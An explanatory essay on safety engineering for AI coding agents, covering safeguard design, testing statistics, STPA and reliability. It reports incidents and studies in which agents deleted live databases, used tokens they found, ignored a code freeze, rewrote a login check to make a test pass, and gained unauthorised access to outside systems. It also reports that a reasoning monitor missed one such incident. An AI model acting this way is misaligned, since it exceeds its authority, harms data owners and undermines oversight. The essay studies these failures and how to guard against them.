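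For inherently safe design, Varshney recommends models that people can interpret and inputs that cause the outcome, so that designers can find and remove accidental patterns in the data. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) adds that explaining an opaque model afterwards is not enough, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. Varshney's procedural safeguards include public access to code and data, and software that guides inexperienced users.

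A model can fail safely by declining to answer and passing the case to a person, but it is hard to decide when it should. A classifier usually declines when a case lies close to the boundary between two answers, but the case's distance from that boundary means little in a region with no training examples. Varshney therefore recommends that a person examine every case with a rare combination of features, however confident the model appears. A coding agent could follow the same rule with unfamiliar files. Passing cases to a person only works if there is time to ask, and Varshney and Alemzadeh note that a system that acts within milliseconds needs something like a dead man's handle instead.

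### Hazards when nothing has broken

Much of traditional safety analysis starts from a fault, such as a failed sensor, a broken wire or a crashed program, and traces what happens next. This misses accidents in which every part works as designed. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers these under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It applies when the designed behaviour is not good enough for the conditions, as when a working camera and classifier mistake a white lorry for the sky. Engineers have little experience of such cases, so they look for them with prototypes and simulations. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes these as often massive but still incomplete.

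A side effect seems to be a clear example of a system going wrong when no part has failed. When the cleaning robot breaks the vase, its motors, sensors and planning all work. The robot also passes Lindner and colleagues' oracle test. The nuTonomy taxi that waited for gulls had no broken parts either.

Strictly speaking, the broken vase is the harm, and the hazard is a robot that moves among fragile objects with a goal that ignores them. Engineers can look for the hazard before anything breaks. Some side effects involve no hazard in this sense. For example, an agent that corrects a spelling mistake in an unrelated file may exceed its authority but is unlikely to harm anyone.

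An incomplete goal can itself be counted as a fault. Avižienis and colleagues treat a specification that misdescribes the system's purpose as a source of failure, and IEC 61508 lists omitted requirements among the causes of dangerous failures. On this reading, the robot was faulty from the start, but calling the omission a fault does not help anyone find it. An engineer will probably notice the danger to the vase by asking what happens if the robot takes the shortest path, but never by asking what happens if the wheel motor stops. Side effects therefore fit better with ISO 21448's approach, except when they come from a slip or a breakdown.

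### A worked example: an agent that can delete data

A hypothetical online shop has a coding agent that does 1,000 maintenance jobs a year. Of these, 900 need only a test copy of the customer database and 100 need the live database. The agent has a password for both.

The hazard is that the agent can permanently delete customers' orders during a job that doesn't require it. Nobody would be injured, but rebuilding the records would take staff 400 hours. Possible causes include test and live databases with similar names, old records that look abandoned, a vague request such as "clean up the database", and a person who approves commands without reading them. None of these requires a component to fail, although a clean-up script that crashes halfway could also cause the loss.

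Suppose that on one job in 500, or twice a year, the agent tries to delete live records that somebody needs. Without safeguards, the expected loss is 2 × 400 hours = 800 hours a year. Each of the four strategies suggests a way to reduce this loss.

| Strategy | Measure | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | No password for the live database on the 900 jobs that don't need it | The agent finds a password in a file |
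| Safety reserves | Backups in a separate account, which the agent can't reach | Staff notice the loss after the last good copy has expired |
| Safe fail | Deleted records stay recoverable for 30 days | The agent uses a command that erases them at once |
| Procedural safeguards | A person confirms each deletion | The person approves without reading |

Withholding the password reduces the expected loss to 80 hours, because only 100 jobs can now go wrong. The shop also has to remove stray passwords, since one left in a file like .env.old would give the agent access again. If staff usually notice a loss within a week, keeping backups for four weeks provides a safety factor of 4.

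Suppose next that confirmation stops half of the remaining mistakes, and that recoverable deletion and backups each fail one time in 20. The expected loss falls from 80 hours a year to 40, then 2, then 0.1, or six minutes. But this calculation is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If the password for the live database also lets the agent erase the backups and the recoverable records, a single mistaken command could defeat both safeguards, and the expected loss could rise back to 40 hours. Rausand counts a safeguard as a separate layer of protection only if it is independent. The shop therefore gains more from keeping its backups under a different password than from adding another safeguard under the same one.

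Guide 51 ranks inherently safe design first among measures for reducing risk, because it is likely to stay effective. Guards and protective devices come second, followed by information for users, who may not follow it. A confirmation prompt combines the last two, because the harness can make the agent wait for an answer but cannot ensure that the user considers the question carefully.

By these figures, the prompt may not be worth including. With the other three measures in place, it reduces the expected loss by about six minutes a year, but answering the prompts would take more than eight hours if each of the 100 live jobs produces five that take a minute each. This is the same kind of calculation as the one against lifeboats, and Hansson's reply applies, because the estimate that backups fail one time in 20 could be badly wrong. The shop could reduce this uncertainty by testing whether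 its backups can be restored. It should also check the safeguards for new hazards, since every backup is another copy of customers' details that someone could steal.

### What testing can prove

The shop might prefer to test the agent until it is satisfied that the agent doesn't delete things it shouldn't. The mathematics of this is discouraging. If the agent makes a destructive mistake with probability *p* on each run, the probability of *n* runs without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, with 95% confidence, one solves

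(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

After *n* clean runs, *p* is approximately 3/*n*, so for 500 clean runs it is about 0.6%, or one mistake in 167 jobs. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs. At ten minutes each, these would take nearly six years if run one after another, though the shop could run many at once. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 474,000.

For comparison, Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent 130 times on their airline tasks. If an agent had never failed, that would only have shown that its failure rate was below about 2.3%, and the evidence would have been weaker than from 130 different tasks because the runs repeated the same 26.

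Even 300,000 runs are convincing only under strict conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testers must draw the cases at random from real use, reproduce the real environment, and judge every result correctly. Testers must also have reason to believe that the future will resemble the past. A new version of the model would put that in doubt, so the shop might have to start testing again. Bloomfield and Rushby say that typical AI benchmarks do not meet these conditions.

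Aircraft makers face a much harder target, roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which would take about 115,000 years to test on one machine. They meet it by examining the design as well as testing it, which gives them some confidence that the design has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are 95% sure of this beforehand, a period of failure-free testing supports a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times as long. Without such knowledge, *n* hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another *n*. Neural networks are too opaque for engineers to gain the same confidence by inspecting them.

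Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components that engineers can verify. If 500 clean runs show that the agent makes a dangerous attempt on at most 0.6% of jobs, and 3,000 clean trials show that a guard misses at most 0.1% of such attempts, the combined rate is about 6 in a million, as long as the agent's mistakes are not the kind the guard tends to miss. That is below the shop's target of 1 in 100,000, and showing it takes 3,500 tests instead of 300,000.

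Guards also have limits. Bloomfield and Rushby note that it is hard to build a guard for a self-driving car that doesn't itself need AI to see the road. Guarding software is easier in one respect, because an ordinary permission check can determine which database a command would change. But it can't determine whether the user still needs an old file such as .env.old.

### Hazards that arise between components

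Complex systems also fail because sound components interact badly. Bloomfield and Rushby give Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447 as examples. They suggest that such failures often result from drawing the system's boundary around only the machine and its immediate users, leaving out the surrounding organisation and society.

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such problems. It treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, they ask whether a hazard could result if the controller doesn't take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for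 too long or too short a time. Finally, they look for reasons each of these might happen.

In the online shop, one control action is a person's approval of a deletion. This could go wrong in several ways: the approval step could be missing for a certain kind of command, the person could approve a deletion in the live database thinking it was the test copy, the prompt could appear after the deletion has begun, or an approval for one job could remain valid for the next. The person might confuse the two databases because the prompt shows the command but not the database's name. In that case, the agent, the harness and the prompt would all be working as designed, and the person could read the prompt carefully and still make the wrong decision.

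Roel Dobbe, a researcher on technology and public policy, applied this tradition to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argues that design choices in the model alone can't make an AI system safe, and that a hazard analysis has to include the system's context of use, the people it affects and the institutions around it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Dobbe compare the vocabulary of Amodei and colleagues' paper with real incidents. They conclude that it describes many of the problems, but that explaining how systems and their safeguards fail in use requires a wider social and technical frame. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues used STPA on a system that monitors drug prescriptions and on face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

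A fuller analysis does not guarantee a safer system, because each new safeguard adds complexity. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and depend closely on one another. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which confused the operators. A second AI that reviews the first one's commands could also confuse operators if the two disagree and neither gives a clear reason.

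### Assurance cases and the new standards

Engineers must combine test results, design reviews and hazard analyses to reach a decision. Many use an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe its three elements as claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. Evidence supports the smaller claims, which together support the main claim.

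The online shop's main claim might be that its agent permanently destroys live customer data on fewer than 1 in 100,000 jobs. Three other claims could support it. The first would be that the agent has no live password on most jobs, supported by a review of account permissions. The second would be that the guard misses at most one dangerous command in 1,000, supported by the 3,000 trials. The third would be that the agent can't reach the backups, supported by the results of a trial restoration. This layout makes weak points easier to see. For example, a critic could ask whether the 3,000 commands resembled those the agent really produces. An assurance case can also be persuasive when the system is unsafe, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to challenge each case.

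Standards for using AI in safety systems are still incomplete. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) describes methods for three situations: using AI inside a safety function, using a conventional safety function to guard AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to design safety functions. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to set requirements for the same three situations, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards institute. A separate part with examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on 11 April 2026.

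IEC 61508 is also being revised, and the third edition of its software part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, entered the final-draft stage on 1 June 2026. A draft of the new edition from BSI, the British standards body, sorts AI software into classes. It covers class I, which existing safety methods can handle, but covers class II only in combination with TS 22440. These documents mainly concern machinery, vehicles and similar equipment, so an office agent that deletes files would probably fall outside them unless its work affected a safety function. Putting a conventional guard around the AI would still suit such an agent well.

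### Agents without a bounded use

All of these methods begin with a description of what a system is for. Under Guide 51, designers identify the intended use, the reasonably foreseeable misuse, and then each hazard. This is feasible for a pressure valve but harder for a general-purpose agent, which may be asked to book a flight, edit a contract and reorganise a laboratory's data in the same afternoon. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that analysts of such a system would have to consider every function it might perform and every setting it might work in. Varshney and Alemzadeh found a similar problem in machines such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, which can produce so many outcomes that listing them all is close to impossible.

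One reply is to analyse each deployment separately. The shop doesn't need to know everything its language model could do, only what the model can do with the shop's tools and passwords. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a narrow use removes some hazards, since a system for medical advice doesn't need to answer questions about chemical weapons. This works as long as the deployment actually limits what the system can do. An agent with three specific tools has a short list of possible actions, but one with a command line can do almost anything the computer allows.

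Analysts can also start from the things worth protecting. The shop can't foresee every reason an agent might delete its orders, but it can find every account with permission to do so. Safety reserves such as backups are useful for the same reason, because they protect against misread requests, software bugs and causes nobody has thought of. For some of the remaining hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest imagining a careless or malicious person in the AI's place. They believe this would have warned Microsoft about Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter and was repeating racist abuse within a day.

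These replies are strongest for harms like data loss, where the owner knows what could be lost and can keep a copy. They are weaker when an agent sends a confidential document to the wrong person, because a backup can't undo the disclosure. The shop could still block messages to outside addresses, but a general assistant often needs to send them. Its owner then has to accept a risk that is hard to estimate or give up some of the generality that makes the assistant useful.

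## Whether a system can be reliable and still unsafe

An assistant might send a confidential document to the wrong person once in a thousand messages, or every time it receives a certain request. People disagree about whether both are failures of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues count safety as one of the four dimensions of reliability, so for them an agent that does harm is less reliable, even if it does so consistently. Avižienis and colleagues' definitions allow a similar reading, because under them a system can fail while following its specification.

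In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson treats reliability and safety as different properties: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." But Fowler and Pierce complain in *Safety Engineering* that standards in some industries have encouraged safety assessments that cover little except reliability.

### The Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examines five space missions that went wrong. One was the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that reached Mars in December 1999 and was never heard from again. Its engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. A magnetic sensor in each of its three legs detected touchdown, but the sensors also tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, about a minute before landing. The software probably mistook one of these signals for touchdown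 and shut down the engines at an altitude of 40 metres, causing the lander to fall.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory managed the mission. Its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) calls the early shutdown the probable cause and estimates that the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4. The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can confirm this, but later tests support it. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and accepted a touchdown after two positive readings in a row, so a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always count as a landing. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander at Martian temperatures, and each time at least one leg gave a false signal of 25 milliseconds or more.

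Leveson writes that in most such accidents the components "operated according to their specifications" and the disaster came from their combined behaviour. Whether the lander's software met its specification depends on which specification is meant. The requirements for the whole spacecraft ruled out using touchdown data above 12 metres, a limit that engineers later raised to 40. According to JPL, the separate software specification omitted this rule. The programmers' code met the requirements they had. At 40 metres, the software checked whether any sensor was stuck on. The false signals had ended by then, so every sensor passed, and the software acted on the touchdown it had recorded a minute earlier. Engineers corrected the next lander's software by adding one line of code that cleared this record.

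So the software met its own specification but violated the requirements for the spacecraft, and JPL describes it as "not properly implemented". Leveson's main point still holds after this correction. The software would have responded to the same signal in the same way on every landing, and a more dependable computer would also have shut down the engines.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, lost in 1996, illustrates this even better. Its guidance system had a backup computer, which is a standard way to make hardware more reliable. Both computers received the same unexpected input and shut down, as their designers had intended. The rocket then broke up and exploded.

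### Four file-tidying agents

Reliability and safety can combine in four ways. Suppose a company tests four agents, each on 100 identical copies of a folder that contains some rubbish and the only backup of a database. The backup's name makes it look disposable. An agent counts as reliable if it tidies the folder every time, and as safe if it leaves the backup alone. When an agent doesn't tidy the folder, it stops without changing anything. The last two columns use Rabanser and colleagues' formulas and count the loss of the backup as a severe violation.

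| Agent | Runs that tidy the folder | Runs that delete the backup | Outcome consistency | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable and safe | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reliable and unsafe | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Unreliable and safe | 60 | 0 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Unreliable and unsafe | 60 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.8 |

The agent that always deletes the backup gets the same consistency score as the one that never does. However, it is easier to catch than the agent that deletes the backup on 20% of runs, because a single trial on a copy of the folder would reveal the problem. The 20% agent would get through five trials without deleting the backup about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But if the company runs the agent that always deletes the backup on the real folder without a trial, it loses the backup on the first run.

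The agent that often stops wastes its owner's time but loses no data. It is safe only because doing nothing is harmless in this case. An aircraft whose engines often stop is not safe, so some systems must be reliable to be safe. In *Relationship of reliability and safety*, an email discussion among safety engineers, one participant points out that a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all possible systems. Leveson's examples therefore prove her general statement, but they don't show how often reliability and safety go together in practice.

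Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability and safety can diverge, and warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user intends. They describe two hypothetical file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents and overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild. So part of the disagreement is about whether "reliability" should cover how much harm an agent's failures cause.

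### Three layers of expectation

One way to reconcile the two sides is to ask what the agent is supposed to do reliably. People's expectations have three layers: the written specification, the user's instruction, and what the user takes for granted. For the file-tidying agent, the specification might be to remove any file whose name matches a list of patterns, including "old". The instruction is to clean up the folder, and the user takes for granted that the company will still have its database backup.

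An agent that deletes the backup every time follows its specification perfectly, and arguably follows the instruction too, but every time it violates an expectation the user takes for granted. Leveson's distinction is clearest when reliability means meeting a specification. The claim that every negative side effect is a reliability failure is true only if reliability includes meeting unstated expectations.

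Even then, the car that splashes pedestrians counts as unreliable only if reliability includes what the pedestrians take for granted as well as what the passenger expects.

This broader meaning of reliability fits how people complain about software, since someone who has lost a backup will be unhappy even if the software met its specification. But it makes reliability much harder to measure because, as Rabanser and colleagues note, an agent's result can look acceptable and still violate an implicit constraint.

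Suppose the right way to tidy a folder depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a file is the only copy or whether another program still reads it. These facts can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or just over a million. At ten minutes per run, testing each combination once would take about 20 years of computer time, and the tests would still miss any relevant fact left off the list.

The lander's engineers had this problem on a smaller scale. They tested the software with a sensor stuck on, and it correctly ignored that sensor. According to JPL, this gave them some confidence, but nobody tested a signal that came and went. They also unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring error kept the sensor signals from registering, and they didn't repeat the test after fixing the wiring. An engineer testing the next lander found the fault by accident, after pressing a touchdown button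 too early, releasing it, and being surprised when the engines later shut down.

Testers can reduce the problem by checking for losses instead of listing expectations. STPA also starts from losses. A program can check the rule "No file becomes unrecoverable" after every run, and the rule covers the backup even if nobody knew it was there. However, each kind of loss needs its own rule, and this one would not detect an agent that emailed the backup to a stranger.

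The broader meaning of "reliable" can also mislead buyers. If a reliable agent is one that never does anything people would object to, then reliable agents are safe by definition, but no benchmark can show that an agent meets this standard. A vendor's figure of 99% reliability almost certainly refers to a list of specified tasks.

### Harm that is not a side effect

A system can cause harm that its user fully expects. Suppose an employee with a grudge tells an agent to delete a colleague's backups, and nothing in the agent's specification forbids this. The agent does what the employee asked and expected, so the loss is a result of misuse, not a side effect.

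Whether preventing such harm is part of AI safety depends on how the term is defined, and researchers define it differently. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They reject two narrower definitions, one limited to catastrophic risks from future systems and the other to the methods of safety engineering. They accept the use of those methods but don't think research must use them to count as AI safety.

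Their first argument is that a definition should explain what the field's central projects have in common. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of its training data, so it would be arbitrary to count only research on the bomb-making instructions as safety research. Limiting the field to engineering would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power. Their second, practical argument is that definitions influence which projects get money and which experts governments consult, so a narrow definition could lead people to neglect effective ways of reducing harm.

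By the same reasoning, avoiding side effects is too narrow a definition of AI safety. It excludes misuse, such as the employee's revenge, and systems with harmful goals, such as a sales agent that a company rewards for getting customers into debt. Yet the same safeguard can work against several of these problems. Backups under a separate password protect a company from a careless agent, a vengeful employee and an agent trying to destroy data.

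The practical argument is the weaker of the two. It assumes that one community can compare very different projects on their merits, but researchers with a narrower focus might do more good by becoming expert in it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are also defining a field of research, and their definition doesn't determine when a particular system is safe. Researchers can accept it and still study side effects as one problem among several, as Amodei and colleagues did. A definition based on harm also leaves open what counts as harm, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that safety research mostly takes the answer for granted.

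### Whether more consistent agents do less harm

Whether agents do less harm as they become more consistent is an empirical question, not a matter of definition. The best available evidence suggests that safety can improve without much improvement in consistency. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models committed fewer rule violations, while their consistency barely changed. Larger models also tended to be safer than smaller ones but were often less consistent.

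This evidence is weak. With only 15 models, even a correlation of 0.5 between consistency and safety would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Newer models also differ from older ones in accuracy and in how companies trained them to behave, and either difference could explain the drop in violations.

A better study would give many models the same tasks, tools and permissions, and plant hazards such as a disposable-looking file that holds the only copy of something important. It would run each task many times and record harmful actions separately from success. The researchers could then check whether, among models of similar accuracy, the more consistent ones did less harm. They should also record whether each model's harmful actions happen on every run of a task or only on some, because greater consistency can't remove harm that happens every time.

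Researchers could also change the consistency of a single model, for example by having it write five independent plans for each task and follow the majority decision about the file. If the model would delete the file on 20% of ordinary runs, majority voting reduces this to about 6%. If it would delete the file on 80% of runs, voting increases this to about 94%. Voting makes the model's usual choice more common, so it should reduce harm from hazards the model usually avoids and increase harm from those it usually misses. Three of the four coding agents that Qu and colleagues tried destroyed .env.old, so making agents more consistent could lead to more deletions of files like that one.

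## Whether side effects depend on the model or on the permissions around it

An agent can delete a file like .env.old only if its model issues the command and its harness carries it out. To prevent such losses, a company can look for a better model or restrict what the model can do. Public accounts of accidents often blame either the model or its permissions, though both were necessary for the best-documented accidents to happen.

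### Three accidents with coding agents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, and according to SaaStr he warned it eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It could do so because Replit used a single database for both development and live data. When Lemkin asked about the deletion, the agent replied that it had panicked and that the data could not be recovered. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin then recovered the data manually. According to the German news site Heise, the records were real but the app was only a demonstration. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said the company was separating development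 databases from live ones.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete volumes. Afterwards, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken.

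Railway, the hosting company, gave its account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway had not made it obvious which kind to choose. People who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately.

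Crane at first believed that the newest usable backup was three months old, and spent a Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records. But Railway also kept backups at another site. Crane and Railway's chief executive both say that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two making contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, which also protects against human mistakes. Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, another customer wrote on Railway's support forum, "I deleted the wrong one" (*Postgress volume lost*).

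An accident from September 2026 is less certain. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relays a developer's claim, from a Reddit post that no longer exists, that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds after being asked to repair software for analysing stock-options data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says one task was to rebuild a testing environment containing junctions, which are links to folders stored elsewhere. The agent allegedly treated the links as ordinary folders and deleted the live files they led to. It also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery, and Reddit users criticised the lack of a remote backup. The agent must have had permission to delete files outside the testing environment, but it is unclear whether the developer had approved the command.

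In all three cases, a simple restriction on the agent's permissions would have prevented the loss. Lemkin's agent could have built the app without access to live records, Crane's agent could have done its job without a token for the whole account, and the third agent had no need to delete anything outside the testing environment. But a better model would also have prevented the losses, by obeying the freeze, asking about the credentials or checking where the links led.

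A careful model and tight permissions multiply each other's protection. Suppose a company's agents attempt 100 harmful deletions a year, the permissions let half of them through, and a fifth of those are irreversible. The company then suffers 10 permanent losses a year. Halving any of the three numbers halves the losses, so the company can't meaningfully say how many of the 10 are the model's fault. It can still ask which number is easiest to reduce. News reports are a poor guide to this, because people rarely publicize a deletion that a permission check stopped.

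### The same model in four harnesses

Qu and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of the same models in different harnesses on the same tasks, using OverEager-Bench, a benchmark of 500 scenarios. They tested six models and four harnesses (Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) in about 7,500 runs. The runs covered 15 of the 24 possible pairings of model and harness, and only three of the models ran in every harness.

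The scenarios began as 101 hand-written cases covering 24 kinds of overreach, and a program generated five variants of each. Every scenario contains traps, actions that the request does not authorise, and the agent can complete the task without triggering any of them. In one scenario, a test fails because a login check rejects it, and the user asks the agent to make the test pass. Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, rewrote the check to let everybody in.

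To check that careless agents would trigger more traps than careful ones, the researchers wrote a cautious, a moderate and an overeager script for each scenario. They kept a scenario only if the cautious script triggered fewer traps than the overeager one. This check excluded none of the 505 candidates, though five were dropped as duplicates. During each run, software recorded the agent's commands and compared the files before and after. Fixed rules then determined whether the agent had overstepped.

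The percentages below are the share of runs in which the agent triggered at least one trap.

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that the harness matters more than the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. OpenHands also completed the most tasks, so its low rates were not a result of doing less.

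The conclusion that the harness matters more than the model depends heavily on OpenHands. The gap between the best and worst harness for a given model averages about 16 percentage points, compared with about 8 between the best and worst model for a given harness. Without OpenHands, both averages are about 9. The models' ranking also changes with the harness. Sonnet 4.6 was the worst of the three in Claude Code and the best in Codex CLI, so a buyer can't identify the safest model without knowing which harness will run it.

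OpenHands had the best overall record of the harnesses, but it overstepped in 20% of clean-up tasks, compared with 8% for Claude Code. None of the OpenHands cases involved MiniMax-M2.7, so GLM-4.6 must have overstepped in about 10 of its 25 clean-up tasks. The choice of model therefore made a large difference on these tasks within the same harness.

The study shows that the harness matters, but not that permissions explain why. Qu and colleagues switched off the prompts that ask a user to confirm an action, so no harness could rely on a person to stop a bad command. The differences must come from something else, such as the instructions each harness gives the model, the tools it provides, or its method for determining when to stop. The researchers credit the way OpenHands asks before it continues, but they did not test this separately from its other features.

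The 27.7% figure needs some caution because it may be based on fewer than 500 runs. For that combination, the study reports 14 critical violations and says 8.8% of runs had at least one. But 8.8% of 500 runs is 44, which is more than the number of violations. The numbers would fit a total of about 159 runs. The gap between 27.7% and 1.1% would still be far too large to be chance, but the comparison would be fair only if those runs covered a similar mix of scenarios.

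The rules used to judge the runs were also too strict. They flagged 25 runs in a sample of 50, and human reviewers agreed with 19 of those flags, a precision of 0.76. The reviewers found no violations that the rules had missed, but they could see the rules' verdicts, which may have influenced their own. Qu and colleagues trace the false alarms mainly to scenarios in which a file changes between the moment an agent checks it and the moment it acts. Leaving out those scenarios lowers Claude Code's rate from 12.4% to about 10.5% and barely changes OpenHands's 2.3%, so the false alarms do not explain the gap between them.

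### How much written limits help

Side effects depend on instructions as well as on the model and its permissions. Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a paragraph on what the user had consented to. Removing the paragraph raised the rate of side effects from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6. The abstract reports the GLM-4.6 increase as a result for Claude Code, without naming the model.

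The effect was much smaller in the full benchmark, where the scenarios also varied in four other ways. GLM-4.6 overstepped 2.6 percentage points more often when prompts stated no limits than when they stated explicit ones, and MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped 3.1 points more often. Differences this small could be chance. Results on the small set also varied between runs. When it was repeated with a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the paragraph fell from 21.1% to 6.6%. Stating limits probably helps, but these results don't establish by how much.

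Written limits do not guarantee that an agent will obey them. Lemkin's agent had received eleven warnings, and Crane's had standing rules against destructive commands. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement has to happen in the token system and the programming interface. A token that could only manage domains would not have let the agent delete the volume, whatever the model had read or ignored.

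### Different models under the same conditions

Some evidence suggests that models newer than those in OverEager-Bench are more careful. Developers publish much of this evidence in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic built a test for Claude Mythos Preview in which the model takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects. The model is short of time and can't ask anyone for guidance. It fails if it does something destructive or gives up without looking for a safe solution.

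*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed this test 25.0% of the time and Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS accident, 8.2%. Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time. The permissions were the same for each model, so the models themselves behaved differently, at least in the test. It is less clear whether the difference carries over to ordinary work, because another model simulated the results of every command, and a model that recognises a test may be more careful than usual. When outside testers examined an early version of Mythos Preview for other kinds of misconduct, it mentioned in 12% of cases that it might be in a test.

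Anthropic ran a second comparison on records of real internal coding sessions. It cut each record off just before a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, then had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each choose the next action. Mythos Preview chose a destructive action less often, though the size of the difference depended strongly on which sessions were used. Both models chose one less than half the time, even though every original session had included a destructive action at that point, which suggests that many such actions are partly due to chance.

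A model that makes mistakes less often can still cause more accidents if people use it more. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was less often reckless with tools than earlier models but was involved in more incidents, mostly because people were using it for more things. A model that makes mistakes a third as often but does five times as much work will cause about two thirds more accidents. If people also grant better models wider permissions, each accident may do more damage.

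Newer models are not always safer. In a later system card, Anthropic rates Claude Mythos 5 as roughly level with Opus 4.8 on its tests of behaviour and slightly behind Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Analysis of its internal processing suggested that it recognised these actions as transgressions while taking them. If so, telling the model more about what was off limits would not have been enough to prevent them.

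### When both the environment and the model fail

Anthropic weighed the same two explanations after some of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. In July 2026, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In a longer assessment that September, it concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault, because they tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and kept pursuing their task when this could cause harm. The company still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated.

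When Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with added signs that the target had not authorised the test, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but a company could hardly rely on it instead of isolating the tests.

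The assessment also shows how a fault in the model can weaken a safeguard. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour, but it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. A permission check on an account has a similar advantage because it works the same way whatever the model concludes about its environment.

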